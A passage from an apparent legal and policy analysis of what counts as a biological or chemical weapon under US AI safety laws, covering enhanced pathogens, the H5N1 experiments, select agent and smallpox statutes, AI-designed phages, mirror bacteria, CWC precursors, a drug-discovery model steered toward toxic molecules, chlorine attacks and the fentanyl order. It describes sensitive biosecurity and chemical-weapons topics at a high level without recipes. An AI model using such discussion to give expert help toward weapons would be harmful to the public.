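| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ricin from castor beans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic saxitoxin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Botulinum toxin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poisonous variant of ricin, designed with AI | Probably | Yes | Depends on its structure and origin |
| Poisonous protein unlike any natural toxin | Unclear | Yes | No |
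| Tetanus toxin made harmless for a vaccine | No | No | No |

The ordinary meaning of "weapon" covers modified toxins. If somebody poisons a crowd with modified ricin, people will call it a biological or chemical weapon without asking how much its structure differs from that of natural ricin. A developer that tested only for toxins on a published list would miss the risk from modified ones.

New variants may also matter more under the AI laws than known toxins. Levenderis found his instructions on the internet, so the laws' exclusion for publicly accessible information might cover a model that repeated them. That exclusion is unlikely to apply to a variant nobody has described. But the laws cover only general-purpose models above the computing threshold, so a specialized protein design program would usually fall outside them. If a frontier model ran such a program for a user, the developer's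 duties would depend on whether the model itself contributed materially to the risk.

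## Enhanced and engineered pathogens

Scientists sometimes alter a virus or bacterium so that it spreads more easily or does more harm, usually to learn what it could become in nature. Such a pathogen could kill far more people than a jar of ricin because it can pass from person to person. But the alteration alone doesn't make it a biological weapon in everyday English or under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), since both definitions depend mainly on why someone has it. New York's penal code would count it as a weapon anyway, and a federal research policy of July 2026 restricts such work whether or not its purpose is peaceful.

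### The bird flu experiments of 2012

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2012, research groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each published a paper on altered versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers usually use as a model for humans.

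The scientists defended the work as preparation for a pandemic. It suggested that H5N1 could become contagious among mammals, which some experts had doubted, and it identified warning signs that health agencies could look for in wild strains. Critics thought these benefits were speculative and feared that the virus would escape or that somebody would copy it. A US advisory board first asked both research groups to withhold details, then supported publishing revised papers.

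These viruses were not weapons under any purpose-based definition. The BWC allows agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, and section 175, the federal criminal statute, also exempts "bona fide research". The U.S. Code includes Congress's statement that nothing in the 1990 act "is intended to restrain or restrict peaceful scientific research or development". A critic could still argue that contagious H5N1 is a "type" of agent that no peaceful purpose justifies. That argument seems weak, because "bona fide" most naturally means genuine, and the critics mostly thought this research was genuine but reckless.

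Their language fits that view. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson argues for banning such experiments and accuses the two groups of turning bird flu into "a novel human pathogen". The phrase is harsh, but it doesn't call the virus a weapon.

Because both papers are public, the AI laws' exclusion for publicly accessible information would probably cover a model that only repeated them.

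### "Biological agent" in section 178

Section 178, the source of the federal definition of "toxin", also defines "biological agent". In the U.S. Code, the term covers any microorganism or infectious substance, and any "naturally occurring, bioengineered or synthesized component" of one, that is capable of causing:

- death, disease or another "biological malfunction" in a human, animal, plant or other living organism;
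- deterioration of food, water, equipment, supplies or any other material;
- "deleterious alteration of the environment".

Section 178's definition of a biological agent sets no minimum severity of harm, so it covers a common cold virus and covered H5N1 before anyone altered it. Enhancing a pathogen therefore doesn't change its status under section 178. Enhancement can only affect whether a peaceful purpose justifies having that type of agent.

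Congress had engineered organisms in mind when it amended the definition. In 1996 it added components and any "biological product that may be engineered as a result of biotechnology". In 2002 it dropped the phrase about biological products and added synthesized components. These amendments ensured that the definition covers engineered pathogens, but it treats them the same as natural ones.

The word "component" is harder to apply. A single gene from a dangerous virus is a component, but usually can't cause disease by itself. The phrase "capable of causing" seems to apply to the component, so a harmless fragment isn't an agent. A genome stored as a computer file isn't one either, because it is neither a microorganism nor an infectious substance. A model that outputs a genome therefore hasn't made a biological agent, although it may have helped someone else make one.

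### Lists of pathogens, and the special case of smallpox

Section 175b applies to listed agents, whatever the holder's purpose. Unregistered possession, which prosecutors charged in the *Gibbs* ricin case, carries up to five years in prison. Transferring a listed agent to someone the sender has reason to believe is unregistered is also a crime. The section separately bars "restricted persons" from possessing select agents at all, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Restricted persons include people with convictions for serious crimes, fugitives, unlawful drug users and agents of terrorist organizations.

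Pathogens that threaten only animals or plants are on a separate agricultural list. The crimes of transfer and unregistered possession cover pathogens on that list, but the ten-year offense does not. So a convicted felon who kept foot-and-mouth virus without registering would face at most five years under section 175b.

A list identifies exactly which organisms require registration, but it is a poor test of enhancement because making a virus more contagious generally does not change whether it is listed. A listing also does not show that an agent is a weapon, because registered laboratories may keep listed agents for legitimate work.

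Smallpox is the exception. Section 175c punishes unauthorized possession of variola virus with at least 25 years in prison. It defines "variola virus" as any virus that can cause human smallpox, or any derivative of variola major, the deadlier form, that contains more than 85 percent of the gene sequence of variola major or the milder variola minor.

The percentage of genetic similarity alone could also cover natural relatives of the smallpox virus, including vaccinia, the virus in smallpox vaccines. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Scope of the Definition of "Variola Virus"* summarizes a Justice Department opinion that excludes naturally occurring relatives. The opinion limits the crime to viruses that cause smallpox and those that people have made from variola major or its components.

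Congress also came closer here than anywhere else to calling a pathogen a weapon by its nature. In the findings behind section 175c, it grouped variola with shoulder-fired missiles and atomic and radiological weapons, and declared that no private person has a legitimate reason to hold any of them without government authorization. The statement of purpose calls the whole group "weapons". A court could cite this to argue that smallpox in private hands is a biological weapon whatever the holder intends. The argument would be good for smallpox, but Congress has made no similar finding about influenza or any other pathogen that researchers commonly alter.

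### The outcome test in federal research policy

Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directly addresses enhancement by restricting federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", a term it defines by what an experiment does to a pathogen. The White House replaced the earlier federal rules on such research with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20 and released on July 28.

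The policy covers research with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, if it could also have significant negative consequences for society:

- making the agent's effects more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect;
- increasing its stability, transmissibility or ability to disseminate;
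- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
- generating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The executive order has nearly the same list but covers only research that seeks or achieves one of the listed outcomes, so the policy's "substantial risk" wording is broader. The policy also extends the item on susceptibility from humans to animals and plants.

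Research that meets the definition can't receive federal money, but research that only might meet it can go ahead after an independent body reviews it. The policy gave funding agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and kept the order's suspension of potentially dangerous work in force until the guidance and the review system exist. It governs institutions through their funding, so stopping privately funded work would take further legislation, according to one of its footnotes.

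That footnote weakens a possible argument for prosecution under section 175(b). The policy states that dangerous gain-of-function research should not take place "in any circumstance". A prosecutor could cite this as an official finding that no peaceful purpose justifies the research, so an enhanced virus might be an agent of an unjustified type. But the policy also calls for new laws to stop private research, which seems to imply that existing criminal law doesn't already ban it.

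The outcome test doesn't define a weapon either. The policy mentions biological weapons when it permits medical countermeasures against them, but it doesn't use the term for the products of risky research. According to Wain-Hobson, most of the policy's seven categories appeared in the 2004 Fink Report, a National Academies study of research that terrorists could misuse. The report listed weaponization separately from increasing virulence and transmissibility, which suggests that it treated enhancing a pathogen and weaponizing it as different steps.

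Developers designing tests, though, can apply the outcome test more easily than the treaty's general purpose criterion, because they can judge whether a model gives expert help toward one of the seven outcomes without knowing any user's purpose. The policy also explains how likely an outcome must be for research to have the "potential" to cause it. Relevant experts must expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. The AI laws contain no comparable explanation of "foreseeable".

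The test's vagueness is a drawback. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who want tighter regulation feared the wording would confuse the rules. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) also described a worry that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. An AI company that treated each of the seven outcomes as a sign of a weapon might similarly block useful questions about vaccines and drug resistance.

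Federal rules on synthetic DNA have also moved away from lists. According to *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, from the federal health preparedness agency ASPR, 2010 guidance told DNA suppliers to look for sequences unique to regulated agents. Revised guidance covers every sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, including those from unregulated agents. In November 2026 the government made screening a condition of federal research funding. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* says that starting July 13, 2027, funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow the policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that covering other buyers would require an act of Congress.

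### AI-designed viruses and mirror bacteria

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported using AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They used genome language models, which predict DNA sequences much as a chatbot predicts text, and based their designs on a small, well-studied phage that infects *E. coli*. Of about 300 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses. The phages can't infect people, but RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) called the result a warning sign of what AI could make possible.

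These phages are biological agents under section 178 because they cause death or disease in "another living organism", in this case a bacterium. They aren't on any list of dangerous pathogens, and nobody would ordinarily call them biological weapons. They also aren't weapons under the BWC or section 175, because their purpose was peaceful research and doctors hope to use phages against infections that resist antibiotics. New York's definition of a biological weapon doesn't depend on purpose, so it literally includes a virus that can harm only *E. coli*.

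The outcome test gives a more sensible answer. A phage designed to infect additional strains of bacteria might have an altered host range, but the research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research only if it could also seriously harm public health, farming, the economy or some other critical system. The casualty and property thresholds in the AI laws have a similar effect, so even under New York's definition, help with a harmless phage would almost never create a catastrophic risk.

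Mirror bacteria would be much more dangerous if they worked as some scientists fear. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout. In 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium and that natural predators might not control it.

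A mirror bacterium would be a "microorganism", so it would be a biological agent under section 178 if it could cause disease or damage the environment. A prosecutor might have trouble proving this before anyone had been infected, because the evidence of danger is theoretical. The select agent lists don't include mirror bacteria. A footnote in the 2026 policy counts the "creation of mirror organisms" as enhancing the harmful consequences of an agent. The footnote was probably necessary, since making a new kind of organism doesn't obviously enhance an existing one.

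A mirror bacterium that a laboratory made out of curiosity would be very dangerous, but it would not be a weapon in the ordinary sense. If it were made to kill people, nearly everyone would call it a biological weapon, even though no weapons program had ever used anything like it. Purpose-based definitions give the same results as ordinary usage in both cases. They don't need updating for new organisms, but they don't cover someone who recklessly creates one without meaning harm, provided that the work is genuine research.

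### Four situations under the weapons clause

The table compares the ordinary meaning with four definitions that a court might borrow. It covers only cases where a model gives expert-level help and the possible harm is large enough for the AI laws to apply. Illinois has no definition of its own.

| Situation | Ordinary meaning | BWC and section 175 | California section 11417 | New York section 490.05 | Outcome test in the 2026 policy |
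| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker enhances a virus to kill people | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon if restricted; otherwise arguable | Weapon | Covered |
| Legitimate laboratory enhances a virus, which escapes | Probably not a weapon | Not a weapon if the research justifies its type and quantity | Weapon only if restricted | Weapon | Covered |
| User gets enhancement advice and makes nothing | No weapon exists | No weapon exists | No weapon exists | No weapon exists | Not covered |
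| Attacker spreads a natural livestock disease | Probably a weapon | Weapon | Weapon only if restricted or weaponized | Weapon | Not covered |

Malicious enhancement is the easiest case, and only California's definition poses a problem. An agent that isn't on the state's restricted list apparently counts as a weapon only once somebody has weaponized it, but infected people can spread a contagious virus without a bomb or a sprayer. Federal law avoids this problem better because its definition of a delivery system includes living vectors, a term that on its face covers an infected person.

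It could also be unclear whether an outbreak meets the "single incident" condition in the AI laws, since infections might continue for months and in many countries. If they all came from one deliberate release, it seems natural to treat them as one incident, much as people speak of a single epidemic.

The outcome test doesn't cover natural pathogens, so it excludes the livestock attack and would also exclude an attack with ordinary anthrax. A developer that tested only whether its model could help enhance pathogens would therefore miss some of the best-known biological weapons.

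### Accidental release from a laboratory

One could argue that legislators changed "creation or use" to "creation or release" so that the weapons clause would cover unintended events, such as laboratory accidents.

The word "release" probably covers an accidental escape as well as an attack, since specialists use it for accidents too. The 2026 policy defines biosafety as reducing the risk of "unintentional" exposure to or release of pathogens, and it specifies "intentional release" when discussing deliberate harm. A draft biosafety policy for federally funded laboratories, summarized by the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026), would require reports of any "loss of containment/release" that could put the community at risk.

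But the clause still requires the thing released to be a weapon. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet Union had produced it for a secret weapons program, so this was an accidental release of a biological weapon. A terrorist group's virus could likewise escape before the planned attack. "Release" would therefore cover some accidents even if a court refused to treat research samples as weapons, and the change of wording doesn't show that the legislatures wanted to cover ordinary laboratories.

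A supporter of the broader reading could argue that release itself turns a pathogen into a weapon. California's penal code applies a similar rule to industrial chemicals, but only when someone intends harm, so it doesn't support extending the idea to accidents.

If a university's enhanced flu virus escaped and killed thousands of people, the weapons clause, read in its ordinary meaning, would therefore probably not apply, even if a model had given essential help with the experiment. The virus wouldn't be a weapon under the BWC or section 175 either, unless its type or quantity went beyond what the research could justify. It would be a weapon under New York's definition without the exemptions. This is an uncomfortable gap in laws about catastrophic risk, and a *BMJ* article summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* found that laboratory leaks are not uncommon. Some European wording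 avoids the gap by expressly naming accidents.

The gap probably matters less for testing than for reporting. A model that can help a university make a virus more contagious can give an attacker the same help, so a developer should test for this ability whether or not the developer counts accidents. A developer that leaves accidents out will underestimate the danger, since far more people do legitimate research with viruses than plan attacks with them. If a virus made with the model's help escaped from a lab, a developer that used the ordinary meaning could conclude that it had nothing to report.

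### Advice that nobody acts on

Suppose a user gets expert advice on making a virus more transmissible but does nothing with it. The user hasn't made a pathogen, so there is no weapon under any definition. The advice hasn't caused any harm, so it isn't the kind of critical safety incident that requires a catastrophic risk to have materialized.

Even a harmless conversation can matter to the developer's risk assessment, because the developer has to consider what other users might do with similar advice. The conversation shows that the model can provide the help, but not how many people would use that help to build a weapon.

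Federal research policy applies at a later stage than the AI laws. It doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even when researchers use it "to design novel forms of biological agents", unless a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" is involved. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains that the policy applies when researchers plan to create or modify a dangerous agent that resulted from computational work. A company can't safely assume that the AI laws also exempt design advice, because those laws cover what a model contributes before anyone starts building.

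The answer changes if the user makes the virus and keeps it in a freezer, with no plan to use it. Many English speakers would hesitate to call it a weapon. The BWC would ban the virus unless a peaceful purpose justified it, and idle curiosity is a weak justification for keeping a pandemic virus at home. The user may also have committed the federal crime of unjustified possession under section 175(b). But that subsection does not describe the agent as a weapon, so a court that used it to decide what counts as a weapon would have to treat a rule about unjustified possession as a definition.

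### Livestock diseases and the property threshold

Foot-and-mouth disease almost never infects people, but an outbreak in 2001 cost Britain about £8 billion. An attacker could therefore reach the $1 billion threshold without enhancing the virus or injuring anybody.

The federal definition clearly includes such a pathogen, because section 178 covers disease in animals and plants, and New York's definition includes it too. The ordinary meaning is a little less certain, since people tend to think of human victims when they hear "biological weapon". But history supports including it. German agents in the First World War infected horses and mules to disrupt enemy transport, and the United States later stockpiled a fungus that attacks wheat. Historians describe both as biological warfare, so a deliberate attack on a country's cattle would very likely count.

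The required amount of damage could be harder to establish than the existence of a weapon. Cattle are property, so the value of animals that die or that officials order farmers to kill should count toward the AI laws' $1 billion threshold. But much of the cost of an outbreak comes from canceled exports and lost tourism, and it is doubtful that a lost sale is damage to property. The 2026 research policy's definition of serious consequences expressly includes "asset or trade losses or restrictions", so an attack on livestock could easily meet that standard while falling short of the $1 billion threshold.

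Pathogens can also escape by accident, as foot-and-mouth virus did in 2007 from a site in southern England where one laboratory studied the disease and another made vaccines against it. The virus infected nearby farms, but the outbreak was much smaller than the one in 2001. If a similar escape caused over $1 billion in property damage after a model had given the laboratory expert help, the virus would be a biological weapon under New York's definition, although few people would ordinarily call it a weapon.

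## Precursors, new toxic molecules and industrial chemicals

Chemicals can't multiply as pathogens do, so someone who wants to poison a crowd needs the full amount. They have to make it from other chemicals or take something that industry already produces in bulk. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) counts both the ingredients and the industrial product as chemical weapons once somebody holds them for an attack. This is broader than the everyday meaning of "weapon", which excludes ingredients and covers a tank of chlorine only when somebody uses it, or perhaps plans to use it, to hurt people.

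### What counts as a precursor

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a precursor as any chemical reactant that "takes part at any stage" in producing a toxic chemical, "by whatever method". A reactant is a substance that a chemical reaction uses up, so the definition arguably excludes catalysts, which speed up a reaction without being used up, and solvents that only dissolve the other ingredients.

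Apart from that, the definition has almost no limits. "Any stage" includes the first step of a long process, and there is no minimum toxicity for a toxic chemical. Water and much of an industrial supplier's catalog are therefore precursors to some toxic chemical.

The general purpose criterion keeps this from outlawing the chemical industry. But the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon applies to its parts "together or separately", so a drum of an ordinary industrial chemical is a chemical weapon if its owner intends to turn it into poison for an attack, even if the owner hasn't started and the drum couldn't hurt anyone as it stands.

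The drafters went this far because a treaty that banned only finished agents would have let a government keep thousands of binary weapons. Armies developed these weapons because nerve agents are dangerous to store. Each one holds two less dangerous chemicals in separate compartments, and the chemicals mix and react to form the nerve agent only after the shell or bomb is on its way.

Article II therefore counts the "key component" of a binary system as a precursor. This is the precursor that does most to determine the final product's toxicity, and it reacts quickly with the other chemicals in the system. The definition of "toxic chemical" addresses the same problem by covering chemicals wherever they are produced, including "in munitions".

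Section 229F of the federal criminal code defines both "precursor" and "key component", and the definition of a key component in U.S. Code (1999) closely follows the Chemical Weapons Convention. Someone who holds only a precursor for an attack has committed the same crime as someone who holds the finished agent. If nobody has died, the penalty is also the same, and under the U.S. Code's *Prohibited activities* a judge can impose a prison sentence of "any term of years". The government can instead sue for up to $100,000 per violation, and it then has to prove its case only by a preponderance of the evidence.

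In ordinary English, "chemical weapon" has a much narrower meaning. If police found the drum before its owner had used it, a newspaper would report that he had chemicals for making a chemical weapon, not a chemical weapon itself. But most people would call a loaded binary shell a chemical weapon even though its contents haven't mixed, presumably because such shells are built only to be used as chemical weapons.

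### Help with one intermediate

Suppose dye makers use a chemical, X, as an intermediate, a substance made partway through a longer process. X is also an intermediate in making a lethal gas. A user gets expert-level help from a frontier model with making X, then makes or tries to make the gas without AI.

| What happens to X | Is X a chemical weapon under the CWC? | Is X a chemical weapon in ordinary English? |
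| --- | --- | --- |
| An attacker turns it into the gas and kills sixty people | Yes, from the time he makes X for the attack | No, but the gas is |
| Police seize it before the attacker makes the gas | Yes | No |
| It catches fire in the attacker's garage, and the fumes seriously injure sixty neighbors | Yes | Probably not |
| It leaks from a dye factory and seriously injures sixty neighbors | No, if the amount fits the factory's needs | No |

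When the attacker completes the gas, the two definitions usually lead to the same result. Under the treaty definition, X is itself a chemical weapon, so a model that helped to make X gave "assistance in the creation of" one. Under the ordinary meaning, only the gas is a weapon, but help with X should usually count as assistance in creating the gas. Someone who machines the barrel of a gun has helped to make the gun, and the statutes don't require help with the last step.

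"Assistance" needs a limit, because a model that once taught the attacker basic chemistry also contributed in some sense. The words "expert-level" and "materially" limit it more than "weapon" does. The model's help was material if making a chemical was the step the attacker couldn't manage alone, but it made little difference if any supplier would have sold him that chemical.

The police seizure doesn't meet the casualty threshold, so it isn't a catastrophic incident under either definition, though it could give the developer good reason to revise its risk assessment. The choice of definition matters for the garage fire. Under the treaty definition, the attacker's ingredients were already a chemical weapon, which escaped by accident, and the developer may have to report it. Under the ordinary meaning, the ingredients burned before he had made a weapon, so the developer could argue that there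 is nothing to report, even though the fire injured sixty people and he was preparing a massacre.

When testing a model, a developer should treat X as part of the risk under either definition, because an attacker who wants to hide his purpose will ask about X, not the gas. Checking the model against a published list of precursors would help but wouldn't be enough. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of scientists advising the organization recommended that its staff use AI planning tools to search for new ways of making known agents. The group was particularly concerned about methods that use "uncontrolled or non-scheduled chemicals".

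The group also proposed that the OPCW draw up a list of warning signs of AI misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries on chemistry platforms, anonymous access for sensitive questions, and making toxic chemicals or new variants of them "without legitimate context". The last sign applies the treaty's purpose test to a user whom nobody can question directly, based on whether the visible context explains the work.

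Automated laboratories complicate the example further. The working group describes "cloud labs", companies whose robots carry out experiments that customers send them over the internet, and cites a RAND paper that identified 15 organizations offering such services. If the user had a cloud lab make X, the company would have the chemical and the user would have the hostile purpose. The treaty doesn't specify whose intention counts. It would make sense to count the user's, since he decides what X is for, but the company would then be holding a chemical weapon without knowing it. (It wouldn't be guilty under section 229, which requires knowledge.)

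### Molecules on no list

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by a small American drug company with an AI model that normally proposed possible medicines and penalized predicted toxicity. The company rewarded predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. Some were known nerve agents, and many others were new and were not on any control list.

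The company didn't make any of the molecules. Predictions about untested chemicals are often wrong, and a molecule predicted to be lethal may be impossible to produce or too unstable to store. The OPCW's working group notes that people who wanted to make chemical warfare agents have historically needed ingredients, equipment and practical skill that comes only from experience. It also thinks AI planning tools can now lower some of the technical barriers. Still, the 2022 experiment provides evidence about designing toxic molecules but little about producing them. The model was also small and specialized, far below the computing threshold in the AI laws.

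A list of 40,000 designs isn't a chemical weapon under the CWC, because a description of a molecule isn't a chemical. If somebody made one of the molecules and it was poisonous, it would be a "toxic chemical" even if it were new. The definition depends only on what a chemical does to the body, and covers all such chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". Whether the new chemical was also a weapon would depend on the maker's purpose, as it does for known chemicals.

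The Chemical Weapons Convention has three schedules, each listing both toxic chemicals and precursors. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene. Some entries cover whole families of related molecules, so a new molecule could happen to fall within one, but a chemical outside all of them isn't subject to the same declarations and routine inspections.

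Governments usually list a chemical long after somebody has made it into a weapon. The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s, and a Soviet chemist revealed the program in the early 1990s. In March 2018 somebody used one to poison a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, and a local woman who later came into contact with it died. Member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. It was the first addition to the treaty's schedules since the treaty came into force in 1997.

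Two months later, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. The OPCW found a nerve agent that was similar in structure to the newly listed ones but not on the schedules itself. Hardly anyone doubted that the substances used against Navalny and the former spy Skripal were chemical weapons, and the treaty banned their use even though they were unlisted when they were used.

One criterion for Schedule 1 helps to explain the delay. The first consideration in the guidelines is whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical "as a chemical weapon as defined in Article II". That criterion would make no sense if the list determined what counts as a chemical weapon. Governments can also list a chemical that hasn't been a weapon but poses a high risk of becoming one, though they would have to agree on its danger before anyone had used it. The OPCW edition that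 reprints these guidelines dates from May 2019, so a company still using it as the source of its test list would miss the Novichoks.

The treaty also addresses unlisted chemicals through its definition of a chemical weapons production facility, which depends less on anyone's intentions. The definition covers equipment for the final stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical, or any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no peaceful use above one tonne per year. A new nerve agent invented by a model would fall into the second category because it would have no peaceful use. But the definition excludes facilities that can make less than a tonne, so it wouldn't apply to a small laboratory, where an individual attacker would probably work.

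The 15-member working group, which worked through 2025, accepted that future threats may fall outside the existing schedules. It recommended mapping the molecules that resemble known warfare agents and predicting their toxicity, stability and other properties, so that the OPCW could prepare to detect them. This work is defensive, but its method is almost the same as that of the 2022 experiment. The CWC permits research for protection against chemical weapons, and the results would not count as a "chemical weapon" under either the treaty or the term's ordinary meaning as long as the laboratory kept only what its research needed.

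The working group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but suggests that it could contribute to certification standards for preventing misuse in chemistry. California's law would give such standards some effect, because it requires a developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates international standards. The standards might then influence what developers test for without settling what "weapon" means. The group also counts inadvertent mistakes as AI misuse, so a standard based on its work could cover accidents that the treaty's definition of a weapon leaves out.

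### Chlorine and attacks on chemical plants

German troops released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in April 1915, killing many Allied soldiers. In January 2023, OPCW investigators reported that they had reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped two chlorine cylinders on Douma in 2018, killing 43 people and affecting dozens more. Syria denied it. People called both events chemical attacks, although chlorine is an industrial chemical not listed in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A gas storage cylinder may not be a device "specifically designed" to cause harm, but the convention doesn't require a device for a chemical to count as a weapon.

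The weapons clause clearly covers an AI-assisted attack of that size if a person buys chlorine and releases it in a crowd. Its coverage is less clear if the attacker never owns the chemical. For example, he might break into a plant and open a tank, releasing gas that kills sixty people. The plant's owner held the gas for an industrial purpose, and the attacker had it for only a few minutes. Under the CWC, the attacker's purpose should count while he is using the gas, and California's penal code reaches a similar result by treating the intentional release itself as the weapon. In everyday English, people might say he had turned the plant into a chemical weapon, which is close enough to suggest that the clause covers him.

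The meaning of "chemical weapon" matters even more if the attacker hacks into the plant's computers. The AI laws list cyberattacks separately, but only those in which the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a person directs a model to break into the plant's control system and release the gas, the cyberattack part of the definition doesn't apply. The attack is covered only if the gas is a chemical weapon and the hacking is "assistance in" its release. Both conditions seem to be met on the ordinary meaning of the words, but a company that assigns chemical risks to its chemists and computer intrusion to its security engineers could easily overlook the case.

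Even after a disaster, people may disagree about whether a release was an attack. In December 1984, toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Union Carbide, whose subsidiary ran the plant, has long blamed sabotage by an employee, while critics blame poor maintenance and safety systems that weren't working. Even on the company's account, the employee apparently meant to spoil a batch of chemicals, not to hurt anyone with the gas, so it would be odd to call the gas a weapon. If an AI model had given the employee expert help, its developer might have to judge what caused the release, and whether the gas counted as a weapon, before its reporting deadline.

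### Tear gas and herbicides

The CWC defines a riot control agent as a chemical that isn't on any schedule and can quickly irritate or disable people, with effects that "disappear within a short time" after exposure ends. NACWC's *Information About the Convention* explains that police may use these agents because law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare. Tear gas held by police is therefore not a chemical weapon if the amount is reasonable. On the view that riot control agents are toxic chemicals, the same gas would be a chemical weapon if a private person held it to incapacitate a crowd.

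Tear gas rarely causes lasting injuries outdoors, so the casualty threshold will exclude most uses. But it can kill indirectly. In October 2022, police fired tear gas in a football stadium in Malang, Indonesia, and 135 people died, mostly in a crush as the crowd tried to leave. If an attacker with expert help from a model used tear gas to cause such a crush deliberately, the case would depend on whether tear gas is a chemical weapon, because the AI laws don't require the chemical itself to cause the injuries. Many people would hesitate to call it one, though an attack with so many deaths might change their minds.

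The treatment of herbicides matters mainly for the $1 billion property threshold. The CWC's definition of a toxic chemical covers harm to humans or animals but not plants. An attacker who destroyed $1 billion worth of wheat with a herbicide harmless to people and animals would therefore not have used a chemical weapon under the CWC or section 229F.

Many herbicides can also poison people at a high enough dose, so they meet the CWC's definition of a toxic chemical. Since destroying somebody else's harvest isn't a permitted purpose, the treaty, read literally, covers an attack on wheat with such a herbicide, even if the attacker made sure that it wouldn't hurt anyone. It is hard to see why the classification of an attack on plants should depend on whether the herbicide could harm people. The drafters were mostly leaving the subject to other agreements, since the treaty's preamble recognizes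 an existing ban on herbicides as a method of warfare.

Biological weapons law has no such gap, because federal law treats a wheat fungus as a biological agent if it causes disease in plants. The ordinary meaning of "biological or chemical weapon" might cover attacks on crops with either a fungus or a herbicide. American forces sprayed herbicides over large areas of South Vietnam to destroy forests and crops, and many people describe that as chemical warfare, although the US government didn't accept that it had used a chemical weapon. A careful developer would include herbicides when assessing threats to crops, rather than rely on the treaty to exclude them.

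### The fentanyl order

Fentanyl is a powerful prescription painkiller that is also sold illegally. On December 15, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14367, which designates "illicit fentanyl and its core precursor chemicals" as weapons of mass destruction. Jacobson (2025) reported that no US president had previously classified a narcotic this way. The 2026 national drug control strategy repeats the label, according to Vanguardia's *Fentanilo es catalogado como arma de destrucción masiva por Estados Unidos*.

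The order *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (Federal Register, 2025) bases the designation on the President's general constitutional and statutory powers and doesn't name a statute that defines "weapon of mass destruction". It directs the Attorney General to pursue fentanyl trafficking and the Treasury and State Departments to act against the money behind it. The armed forces must add illicit fentanyl to their plans for domestic chemical incidents. Officials must also consider whether military resources should support law enforcement under section 282 of title 10, which deals with emergencies involving weapons of mass destruction. Agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", and it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

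Most of the lawyers who have written about the order think it has little effect on what legally counts as a weapon. Del Terzo and Dunne (2025), in *When Is a Drug a Weapon?*, point out that an executive order can't amend a definition that Congress enacted. Prosecutors charging a dealer under section 2332a, which makes it a federal crime to use a weapon of mass destruction, would still have to prove that he used a weapon "designed or intended" to kill or seriously injure with toxic chemicals.

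Del Terzo and Dunne see three obstacles to treating a dealer's fentanyl as a weapon. First, chemists developed fentanyl as a medicine, and even illegal fentanyl is made to be taken as a drug. Second, dealers don't want to kill their customers. Third, the statute's words "release, dissemination, or impact" suggest spreading a chemical among people, not selling it to a willing buyer. Del Terzo and Dunne also give the best opposing argument, which is that a kilogram of fentanyl contains about 500,000 lethal doses and some federal definitions require only that a weapon could kill a significant number of people. That makes fentanyl a plausible material for a weapon, but it doesn't show that a dealer's supply is a weapon.

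Mirasola (2026), in *The Fentanyl Executive Order and Domestic Military Deployments*, considers section 229 the administration's best option, because a toxic chemical can be a chemical weapon under that section without any device. He thinks this option still fails, because the Supreme Court in *Bond* read "chemical weapon" in light of chemical warfare, and drug dealing is nothing like that. Mirasola, a law professor and former Defense Department lawyer, found no case since *Bond* in which prosecutors had used section 229 for trafficking in any controlled drug. He also writes that fentanyl isn't a "weapon" or "device" in the ordinary sense of either word. A court would probably start from the ordinary sense when reading the AI laws.

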